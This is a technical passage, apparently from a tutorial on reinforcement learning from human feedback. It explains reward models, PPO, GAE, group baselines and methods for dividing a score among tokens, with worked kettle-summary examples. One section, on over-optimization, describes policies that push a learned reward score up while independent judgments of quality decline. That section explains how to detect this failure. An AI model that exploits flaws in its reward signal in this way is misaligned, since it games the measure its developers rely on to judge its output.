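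A global reward model is therefore worth training when the developer plans to run online training or best-of-N on the kinds of prompts the comparisons cover. The policy will phrase its answers in ways the labelers never read, and global models have done best in this setting. Training one takes only one more run on comparisons the developer already has. Scoring also takes less compute, because a global model runs once per completion, while a DPO scorer has to run both the policy and the reference model.

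The local scorer makes more sense for a developer who has already trained with DPO and wants a quick improvement. Swamy and colleagues found that ranking a DPO policy's samples by the policy's own implicit score improved its results, although a separate global model ranked them much better. The local scorer is also worth trying on subjects far from the training data, given the results on mathematics and code.

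These direct comparisons all used models with at most eight billion parameters, so a developer with a much larger model should repeat the test. One way is to train both scorers on the same preference data, tune the learning rate separately for each, and use each to rank the completions in a few hundred sets from the current policy. People then need to judge only the sets where the scorers pick different winners.

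## Using one score to train every token

Reinforcement learning has to turn one score for a whole completion into a change in the probability of every token. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, gives every token the same credit. PPO trains a second model to estimate which tokens helped, and newer methods fall between the two.

### The same multiplier for every token

For one prompt, the policy's expected score is $J=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Only $\pi$ depends on the policy's weights, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x)$. No program can add up all possible completions, but $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average over completions that the policy samples. Splitting the completion's log-probability into one term per token gives

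$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\right]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score for that prompt. If a completion scores 0.9 and the baseline is 0.6, the update pushes up the log-probability of every token in it with a weight of 0.3. A consistent kettle summary reinforces its harmless list of features exactly as much as its two verdicts.

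Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all completions always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

This requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled completion, given the prompt. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested violations of this condition by predicting the baseline with a small linear model that reads the policy's hidden states. When the linear model read only the prompt, the trained policy averaged 47.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average rose to 50.1% when the linear model also read another completion of the same prompt, but fell to 40.7% when it instead read the completion whose baseline it was predicting.

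### Why longer completions give noisier updates

An unbiased gradient is correct on average over many samples. If a token makes no difference to the score, training raises its probability in good completions and lowers it in bad ones. These changes cancel over enough samples, but not in any single update.

A rough calculation shows how the noise grows with completion length $H$. Given the prefix, each token's gradient $\nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$ averages zero, so gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. If we also treat the multiplier $r-b$ as independent of them, the variance of their weighted sum is proportional to $H$. Making the completion 100 times longer therefore makes the noise's standard deviation about ten times larger. A single decisive token still contributes the same signal, so a developer needs about 100 times as many samples to average the noise away. Zhang (2026),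 in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, makes a similar informal argument about agents that act over 100 turns.

A response's length overstates the variance of its gradient when the policy is nearly certain of most tokens. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has an expected squared norm of $1-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_h)^2$. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and about 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 99%, so the even choice adds 25 times as much variance. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that REINFORCE works on language models, despite its reputation for noise, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, however large its vocabulary.

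### PPO with a score at the end

PPO adds a critic, a model that reads a prefix and estimates the score the finished completion will get. The critic is usually a transformer with a scalar head, like the reward model, but it outputs a value at every position. Training minimizes the squared difference between these values and the rewards that follow.

The reward for each token combines the end-of-sequence rule with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the policy before reinforcement learning:

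$$R_h=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}+\begin{cases}r(\xi)&\text{at the last token}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Averaged over the policy's completions, the summed penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

PPO then calculates how much the outlook changed at each token. With $V(s_h)$ as the critic's estimate before token $h$, the temporal-difference error is

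$$\delta_h=R_h+V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)$$

and $V$ is zero after the completion ends. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the present and later errors, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$\hat A_h=\sum_{l=0}^{H-1-h}\lambda^l\,\delta_{h+l}$$

The general formula also discounts later rewards, but *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes leaving out that discount as common practice for language models.

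Suppose the policy answers the kettle prompt with "Reviewers disagree about it" and an end token, and the reward model gives this completion a score of 1. We leave out the reference penalty for now. The critic's estimates before the five tokens are 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9:

| Token | Estimate before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.443 | 0.5 |
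| disagree | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.6 |
| about | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.180 | 0.2 |
| it | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.295 | 0.3 |
| End token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.1 |

With $\lambda=0$, the advantage is $\delta_h$, so the critic alone determines the credit for every token except the last. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is the final score minus the estimate before the token. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 would give all five tokens 0.5. The critic singles out "disagree" only because it already estimated that such a summary would score well.

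Now suppose we add the penalty with $\beta=0.1$, and the policy gave "disagree" a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.2. The token's reward is then $-0.1\log 2=-0.069$, and its $\delta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.331. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage of "Reviewers" also falls by 0.069, because an earlier token's advantage includes all later rewards.

PPO also limits how far each batch of completions can move the policy. Once a token with a positive advantage becomes, say, 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy generated it, PPO stops increasing its probability. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on human preferences, this limit took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results.

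### How far the score reaches

Suppose the critic gives the same estimate $c$ for every prefix and there is no reference penalty. All the temporal-difference errors are then zero except the last, which is $r-c$. A token $k$ steps before the end receives $\lambda^k(r-c)$. With $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is 0.81 after four steps and 0.006 after 100, and for a token 500 steps before the end it is

$$0.95^{500}\approx 7\times10^{-12}$$

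With $\lambda=1$, the same token receives the whole of $r-c$.

A good critic avoids this by changing its estimate at the token that mattered, so that token's credit doesn't depend on propagating the final score back to it. But the critic has to learn those estimates from the final score, and if its training targets also use $\lambda=0.95$, the score has less weight in the targets for earlier prefixes. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the usual value of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode.

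Yuan and colleagues also found a problem with the common shortcut of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model tends to give unfinished text lower scores, as in Huang and colleagues' scores for the summary ending "leave me alone?" A critic that started with those scores would show gains of 2.10, 2.07 and 0.41 over the last four positions, merely because the text was nearing its end. GAE passes these gains back to earlier tokens. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the earliest tokens got the most inflated advantages, and the policy's answers became much shorter, which ruined its reasoning.

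The proposed remedy, VC-PPO, trains the critic on completions from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins. It then uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% and VC-PPO solved 41.9%.

Even with $\lambda=1$ for the critic, policy settings of 0.95 and 0.99 gave better results (41.3% and 41.9%) than a setting of 1 (29.4%), which passes the whole score back to the policy. On short dialogue answers, however, Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward with $\lambda=1$, and every reduction lowered it. Short answers have less noise to suppress. Ahmadian and colleagues also used ordinary PPO, where the policy and critic share one $\lambda$, so a poorly trained critic may account for some of the lower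 reward at low values.

The critic's estimate $V(s_h)$ adds no bias to the policy's gradient, because it depends only on text written before the token. Yuan and colleagues argue that any critic can therefore be used here without adding bias, but this fails when $\lambda<1$, because estimates for later prefixes then replace part of the actual score and their errors bias the gradient. The constant critic is an extreme case, since it removes nearly all the credit from early tokens.

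A follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, makes $\lambda$ depend on the completion's length. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

with $\alpha=0.05$. For 10,000 tokens this gives 0.998, so credit travels about 500 tokens instead of 20 before fading substantially. The final score's direct weight at the first token is still only about $e^{-1/\alpha}=e^{-20}$, or two billionths, at any such length. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula with $\alpha=1.5$, which raises that weight to about 0.51. So two systems with the same rule can differ enormously in how much they trust the critic.

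### Other completions as the baseline

A developer can do without a critic by sampling several completions of each prompt and comparing their scores. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average of the other $k-1$ scores as each completion's baseline:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

Leaving out the completion's own score keeps the baseline independent of it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of all $k$ scores and, in its original form, divides by their standard deviation. If four completions score 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives advantages of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Subtracting the group average gives 0.75 for the first completion and −0.25 for each of the others, and dividing by the standard deviation changes these to 1.73 and −0.58.

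Including a completion's own score in the group mean makes the baseline depend on that completion, but this only multiplies the RLOO advantage by $(k-1)/k$, so the gradient keeps its direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect. For right-or-wrong scores, *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct answer's advantage becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the group's success rate. The advantage is 1 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 10 on one that it solves once in 100 attempts.

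Both methods assign a single advantage value to a whole completion. Lambert notes that they differ mainly in how they apply the reference penalty and whether they use PPO's limit on updates, and that developers can mix these parts freely.

Sampling groups also reduces the variety of prompts in a batch. Choi and colleagues split the gradient's covariance for $B$ completions, with $m$ per prompt, into two parts:

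$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\frac{m}{B}\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The second part comes from differences between prompts and grows with $m$. With 128 completions, a group size of 8 leaves only 16 prompts. Their method needs two completions per prompt and a small linear model in place of a critic. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 58.1 on 17 benchmarks in mathematics, code and other subjects. RLOO with pairs, whose baseline is just one other score, averaged 56.4, close to the 56.8 of DAPO (a refined version of GRPO) with groups of eight.

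Groups are especially awkward for agents because attempts at the same task can take very different amounts of time. GRPO can't use a short attempt until the slowest one in its group finishes. In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid this wait by storing a running estimate of each prompt's value. They also point out that advantages can average zero over completions but not over tokens. If a 10-token completion has an advantage of 1 and a 90-token completion has an advantage of −1, the average over all 100 tokens is −0.8. An update that weights tokens equally then mostly pushes probabilities down.

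### Fresh continuations from a prefix

A program can easily return to a text prefix by feeding it back to the policy and sampling again. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace the critic. It samples $K$ new continuations from the start of each reasoning step and uses their average score as the value of that prefix. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and all the tokens in the step share this advantage. The extra continuations serve only to estimate values.

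They also used this idea to test PPO's critic, taking the average score of 256 continuations per prefix as a near-exact value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. Yet its explained variance, the usual check on a critic, was a respectable 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can achieve this by separating easy problems from hard ones, which accounts for much of the variation in scores, and still be useless for comparing two steps in the same solution.

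With a seven-billion-parameter policy, PPO's critic and its optimizer need 112 gigabytes of memory. VinePPO saves that memory but must generate much more text. With the default of nine continuations per prefix, a 20-step solution needs about 180 continuations. Each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's for the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 and 3 times faster, respectively, because it needed far fewer training steps.

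These results come from school and competition mathematics with an automatic answer checker. If the score comes from a global reward model, every continuation also needs a pass through that model. An estimate from nine right-or-wrong outcomes is noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.17. For agents, feeding the text back does not restore files or web pages that an earlier action changed. Zhang also warns that feeding the text back may not exactly reproduce the language model's internal state at that point, which adds noise to the comparison.

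### One action or thousands

Ahmadian and colleagues make the case for treating the whole completion as one action, as in a contextual bandit. Since only finished text gets a score, they argue, a critic for unfinished text is an unnecessary model to train and a source of bias. They tested this on Reddit summaries and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with reference answers, and the table shows how often it preferred the policy's:

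| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient per token, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows tests the argument most closely, and they differ by at most three points. Modeling partial completions did not help, but it did little harm. RLOO's larger lead is partly due to its extra samples. PPO's result with Llama looks like a failed run, since its dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples.

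Long reasoning gives more reason to separate good steps from bad ones. A solution may contain a wrong approach, the discovery of the error and a correct second attempt, and a single multiplier reinforces all three. Several teams have compared ordinary PPO, group baselines and improved critics on such tasks:

| Study | Test | Ordinary PPO | Group baseline | Improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | AIME, 8,000-token limit | 5.6 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
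| Yue and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Five mathematics tests, 7B model | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| Hou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Pretraining the critic matters most in Yue and colleagues' system. Without it, the AIME score falls from 60 to 11. Sampling each prompt 16 times also improves their policy, so a critic can be usefully combined with group sampling.

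Results from the "improved critic" of Wang, Li and colleagues support the opposite view of credit assignment. This critic estimates the chance of success from the prompt alone, and every token gets the score minus that estimate. They found that a critic reading the reasoning separated correct from incorrect solutions only near the end, too late to assign useful credit to earlier steps. Their method reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster because it samples each prompt once. A critic with 1.5 billion parameters worked as well as one with seven billion.

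They write that giving every token the same advantage solves the credit assignment problem. Doing so avoids the critic's mistakes, but it still penalizes every correct step in a failed solution as much as the error. In their diagram, they also describe the method's variance as independent of length. That is true of the shared advantage, but the gradient still sums one noisy term per token. Their PPO baseline used standard settings with $\lambda=1$ and no pretrained critic, so the comparison doesn't show that a prompt-only critic beats a well-trained token-level one.

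The evidence for token-level critics is stronger for agents. Hou and colleagues sample each task once, pretrain the critic on a large dataset and update it twice for every policy update. They leave the text that tools return out of the advantage calculation because the policy did not write it. Besides the software result in the table, they report 74.8% on a hard mathematics test with Python, compared with 70.8% for GRPO with the same safeguards against outdated samples. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used this method to train it.

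Reproducing the result may depend on that pretrained critic, which is not public. *Li2SAO* (October 2026) rebuilt the method without it. GRPO then did better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic did better on tasks with many turns, although it started slowly. The paper therefore uses group comparisons until the critic has learned enough, then switches to single samples. For short answers scored by a reward model, RLOO is the simpler starting point. A token-level critic is worth using mainly when attempts are long, sampling groups takes a lot of compute, and there is enough data to train the critic first.

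### When the score rises and quality falls

All of these methods raise the learned score, whether or not it is accurate. In over-optimization, that score keeps rising while independent judgments of the same completions get worse.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this in their summarization project. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with stronger optimization people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed

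$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to each reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe.

The reference penalty limits the effect of errors in the score but doesn't correct them. At the optimum, a completion's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reward model scores a completion 1 point too high and $\beta=0.2$, the error makes that completion $e^5$, or about 148, times more probable relative to the others. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the true score reached at a given distance from the starting policy.

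According to Lambert, developers now use reference penalties less than they used to, and many turn them off for reasoning tasks. Yuan and colleagues set theirs to zero, arguing that a policy can't exploit a rule-based answer checker the way it can exploit a reward model. That reasoning doesn't apply to learned scores, for which Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because text becomes less coherent without it.

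To detect over-optimization, a developer needs a judgment that the policy was not trained on. The developer can save checkpoints at regular intervals of KL divergence, have each answer the same held-out prompts, and ask people to compare the answers with the starting policy's. The developer then plots the win rate beside the reward model's score. If the score rises while the win rate falls, training has gone too far, and the checkpoint with the highest win rate is the one to keep. If both fall, the cause is more likely unstable training, as in the PPO runs whose answers collapsed in length. A strong language model can replace some of the human judges, but a second reward model trained on the same comparisons may share the first one's errors.

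Small declines in win rate are hard to detect. A drop from 60% to 55% equals two standard errors when each checkpoint has about 780 independent comparisons. Ahmadian and colleagues found that win rates generally followed the reward model's scores, except on Pythia dialogue, where RLOO won 47.6% of comparisons with two samples and 43.7% with four. With about 1,000 test prompts, that gap is only 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. They also selected each method's checkpoint by its highest reward on test prompts, which is risky because an over-optimized policy would score best by that measure.

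Developers can also test the reward model on the policy's current output. Every few hundred steps, people compare pairs of new completions, and the developer checks how often the reward model agrees with them. If agreement falls toward 50%, the score no longer distinguishes better answers from worse ones, even if scores are still rising. Best-of-N sampling takes less work and can reveal a problem before training starts. A reward model whose selections get worse as the number of candidates grows is a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

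## Dividing the score among the tokens

PPO's critic assigns credit by predicting the final score. Other methods divide the score into rewards for individual tokens or sentences and pass them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Infinitely many divisions add up to the score, and most of them don't reflect which tokens mattered.

### A split always exists

Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives a number to every prefix and equals the score once the completion is finished, so that $\Phi(s_H)=r(\xi)$. Pay each token the change in $\Phi$ that it brings about. When we add these rewards up, every value in the middle cancels:

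$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big[\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h)\big]=r(\xi)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The rewards add up to the score minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, whatever the values in between are. For the five tokens of "Reviewers disagree about it", which scored 1, using the critic's estimates as the values gives the same rewards as PPO's advantages with $\lambda=0$. Values of 0 before every token give rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the end-of-sequence rule. Values of 0, 7, −20, 3 and 3 give 7, −27, 23, 0 and −2, which also add up to 1.

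None of these choices changes which policy is best. A policy's expected total is its expected score minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect the prompt $s_0$, so subtracting this term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general version of this in 1999, under the name potential-based reward shaping.

The most useful choice for $\Phi$ is the current policy's expected score from each prefix, which makes each token's reward exactly its advantage. Suppose the policy opens with each verdict on the kettle half the time. It follows "recommend" with a matching closing verdict 90% of the time, and "advise against" with one 50% of the time. The expected score is then 0.7 at the prompt and 0.9 after "recommend". In a summary that recommends the kettle and then contradicts itself, the opening receives +0.2 and the closing verdict −0.9. If the policy later learns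 to match every opening, the opening's share falls to zero.

If PPO receives the differences in $\Phi$ as rewards and uses a critic $V$, its temporal-difference errors are the same as if it received the whole score at the end and used a critic $V+\Phi$, because the $\Phi$ terms move from the reward to the critic. A prefix-based split therefore helps PPO only if $\Phi$ gives the critic a better starting estimate than it would otherwise have.

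### Running the reward model on unfinished text

A developer could use the reward model itself as $\Phi$, since it already accepts any text and returns a number. If the model processes text from left to right, applying the scalar head at every position gives all the prefix scores in one pass.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that the scores a reward model gives to prefixes can be arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of finished completions. For example, two reward models could both give 1 to a chosen summary and 0 to a rejected one, while one gives 0 to every prefix and the other gives 5 to prefixes of the rejected summary and −5 to prefixes of the chosen one. Both have a loss of 0.313, so the comparisons give no reason to prefer either.

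The theorem describes what the loss allows, but a real network is more constrained because it uses the same weights at every position. What it learns about finished text therefore affects its scores for unfinished text. Those scores can still mislead, as in Huang and colleagues' example, where the score rose only because the text was ending.

Rashid and colleagues also showed two people 40 pairs of Reddit summaries, most of them cut short, and asked which summary in each pair looked more promising. An ordinary reward model matched their choices on 80% of the full-length pairs, but on only 43% of the pairs cut to half their length and 50% of those cut to a quarter or to three quarters. Each length had about ten pairs, and fewer after dropping ties. People may also have found the fragments hard to judge, in which case even a perfect model would have matched their choices less often.

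Prefix scores matter most in reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy's weights alone and uses the reward model while the text is being written. At each step the program takes the policy's most probable next tokens, often ten, and ranks them by

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_h)+w\,r(s_h\circ a)$$

where $w$ sets the reward model's influence. Khanov and colleagues' ARGS (2024) does this with an ordinary reward model. If that model gave 0 to every prefix, it would affect only the last token.

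### Training a model to score prefixes

The obvious fix is to train on prefixes too. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers for school mathematics to predict, after every token, whether the finished solution will be correct. With enough data, this prediction approaches the expected final score for the policy that wrote the solutions. Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a squared loss to train each prefix's score to match a full-text score. Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2024) has the original policy finish each prefix and trains on the score of the completed text.

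Rashid and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry loss instead. Their method, PARGS, cuts both completions in a comparison to the same length and assumes that the opening of the preferred completion is also preferred:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c^{1:i})-r(y_r^{1:i})\big)$$

Here $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of $y$. No labeler compared these prefixes, and the better summary often has the worse first sentence. With unlimited data, though, the sigmoid of the difference between two prefix scores is the probability that a completion in the dataset starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second.

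*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses three comparisons to show how that dependence on the dataset can cause trouble. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad ones. The best response and the two bad ones share an opening, which therefore wins one comparison and loses two. As a result, PARGS scores the shared opening 0.69 below the mediocre response's opening, even though only the shared opening can lead to the best response.

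They make a similar objection to expected scores. Suppose one prefix leads to a response worth 6 or a response worth −6 with equal probability, while another always leads to a response worth 4. The expected scores are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding picks the second prefix and can no longer reach the best response. Their own method, FaRMA, gives each prefix the score of its best possible extension:

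$$V(s_h)=\max_a V(s_h\circ a)$$

Training alternates between ordinary comparisons of full completions and a squared loss on the difference between the two sides of this equation. Finding the maximum would normally take one call to the reward model per token in the vocabulary. FaRMA keeps the shape of the original output head, so a single call returns a score for every possible next token.

Whether 6 or 0 is the better value for the risky prefix depends on what the policy can do next. Rashid and colleagues argue that a value should not depend on the policy it is supposed to improve. But if the policy still reaches the bad ending half the time, its expected reward from the prefix is 0, and a policy gradient must use that value to compute the advantage. The reference penalty gives a value between the two. With penalty strength $\beta$, the value of a prefix under the best policy is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp(r/\beta)$.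 When $\beta=1$, the penalty is weak enough for the policy to favor the good ending, and the risky prefix is worth 5.31, above the safe prefix's 4. When $\beta=10$, the policy must stay close to the reference policy's odds, and the value falls to 1.70.

### How much the repairs help

Both projects tested their methods on Reddit summaries. Each column below gives the average score of 100 summaries under a separate reward model. The two columns use different models and scales, so scores are comparable only within a column. The standard errors range from 0.14 to 0.33.

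| Method | GPT-2 Large, 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B, 2025 | Minutes to generate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without a reward model | −0.11 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | 1.15 | 29 |
| ARGS (ordinary reward model) | 1.57 | 1.46 | 32 |
| PARGS (trained on prefixes) | 2.36 | 1.56 | 31 |
| FaRMA (best extension) | – | 2.05 | 5 |
| DPO | 0.81 | 2.08 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.41 | 2.05 | 2 |

ARGS did much better than plain sampling in both studies, which it could not have done if the prefix scores were entirely arbitrary. But some of the gain may come from ARGS picking the top-ranked token each time instead of sampling.

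The benefit of training on prefixes shrank from 0.79 to 0.10 between the studies. Even the 0.79 could have other causes, such as the extra epoch for which PARGS trained the finished reward model. With a set of partial comparisons the same size as the original dataset, PARGS scored 1.64, barely above ARGS, and it took 1.5 times as many to reach 2.32. Tuning also had a larger effect than the choice of method. In a separate test with ten candidate tokens, raising the reward's weight from 0.5 to 2 increased PARGS's average from −0.02 to 3.88.

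On the Anthropic dialogue data, the 2024 study found no significant difference between PARGS and ARGS, and picking the best of ten finished answers beat both by more than a point. FaRMA's clearest advantage is speed, as it made about 107 model calls per summary, compared with 657 for ARGS. It also roughly matched PPO without changing the policy's weights. However, PPO needs extra computation only during training, whereas FaRMA has to run its second model for every answer.

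### Dividing by attention

A developer who is training a policy can wait for the completion to end, score it normally and then divide the score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights for this. At the final token, the last layer's attention combines information from all positions, with weights that add up to one. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages these weights over the attention heads, rescales them to cover only the completion, and pays token $t$

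$$R_t=\alpha_t\,r(\xi)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is its weight. The reward model has already computed the weights, so the method costs almost nothing, but the policy and the reward model must divide text into the same tokens.

ABC's weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. The contradictory kettle summary scores 0, so each of its tokens gets 0. If the prompt's arbitrary offset raised the score to 3, ABC would reward both verdicts. If the offset lowered it to −3, ABC would punish the harmless list of features.

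A large attention weight doesn't show that a token caused the score, either. By the last layer, each position already holds information gathered from earlier text, so attention to a full stop may draw on the sentence before it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that ends "powerful and moving story.", where ABC gave much of the credit to the full stop and almost none to the important words before it. Similarly, Nadaf found that the largest direct terms in a reward model's score were a poor guide to what changed it.

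Still, ABC's weights seem to carry some information. On film reviews, Chan and colleagues also tried dividing the score among the tokens according to the policy's attention, which did about as well as assigning the whole score at the end. Using the reward model's attention did better than both. A more direct test would be to replace one phrase at a time, measure how much the score changes, and compare the changes with the weights.

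### A Shapley example with three segments

SCAR measures each segment's effect by comparing scores with and without it. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. A segment's share is the average change in score when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the segments one at a time.

Take the contradictory summary, with an opening that recommends the kettle (O), a list of features (F) and a closing verdict against it (C). Suppose the reward model gives these scores when the missing segments are blank:

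| Segments present | None | O | F | C | O, F | F, C | O, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

There are six orders in which the segments can arrive:

| Order | Change from O | Change from F | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, F, C | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| O, C, F | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| F, O, C | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| F, C, O | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
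| C, O, F | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, F, O | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **−0.1** | **0.2** | **−0.1** |

The shares add up to the score of 0. The two verdicts get equal negative shares, and the list gets a positive share because it is useful. Neither the end-of-sequence rule nor attention could divide the score this way.

SCAR assigns each share to the last token of its segment, which can be a token, a phrase or a sentence. Computing exact shares requires a score for every subset of segments, which means eight scores here but more than a million for 20 segments. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of scores with Owen values, which group neighboring segments and treat the other groups as blocks that are wholly present or wholly absent. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of segments. As printed in Zhang (2025), *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning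 Applications*, a research proposal by one of SCAR's developers, the formula gives each segment the contribution of its entire group, so the shares would not add up to the score.

Cao and colleagues also argue that SCAR avoids the problem with prefixes, which lie outside the reward model's training data, because it divides the score of a finished text. But a finished text with blanks in it lies outside the training data too. In the example, the division depends on the 0.6 that the model gave to the verdict alone, and no comparison taught it that score. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to keep the chosen segments, have the policy fill in the rest several times, and average the scores, but this would take far more computation.

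The arbitrary offset also affects SCAR, because SCAR fixes the score of the empty text at 0. If the offset adds 3 to every other score, the first segment added to the text gets the extra 3. Averaged over all orders, each of the three segments gets 1 more. Centering the scores within each prompt before dividing them would reduce this problem for both SCAR and ABC.

### Shares that depend on later text

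Chan et al. and Cao et al. both prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged. Chan et al. present ABC as potential-based shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to the score times the attention accumulated so far. But this $\Phi$ isn't a function of the prefix, because the score and the attention weights are unknown until the completion ends. Cao et al. rely on a simpler fact, that the token rewards in each completion add up to its score. The same argument works for ABC if the attention rewards replace the reward at the end. One version of ABC gives both, which doubles the total and so halves the relative strength of the reference penalty.

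However, equal totals don't guarantee that PPO will move toward the best policy. PPO credits a token only with rewards given from that token onward, because it assumes that a token can't affect earlier rewards. Shares computed after the response is finished break this assumption, since a later token can change an earlier token's share. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) derives the step-by-step gradient for divided rewards and shows that a step's reward must not depend on later steps.

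We can see the damage by changing only the closing verdict in the kettle summary. If the closing verdict also recommends the kettle, the full summary scores 1. Suppose the two matching verdicts without the list score 0.7, and the other partial scores stay the same. The shares are now 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35:

| Closing verdict | Opening's share | List's share | Closing's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
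| Recommends | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Advises against | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The better verdict raises the score by 1, but its own share rises by only 0.45. The other 0.55 goes to the opening and the list, which the policy had already generated. In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues assign 20% of the score at the end in the usual way, which would raise the verdict's gain to 0.56.

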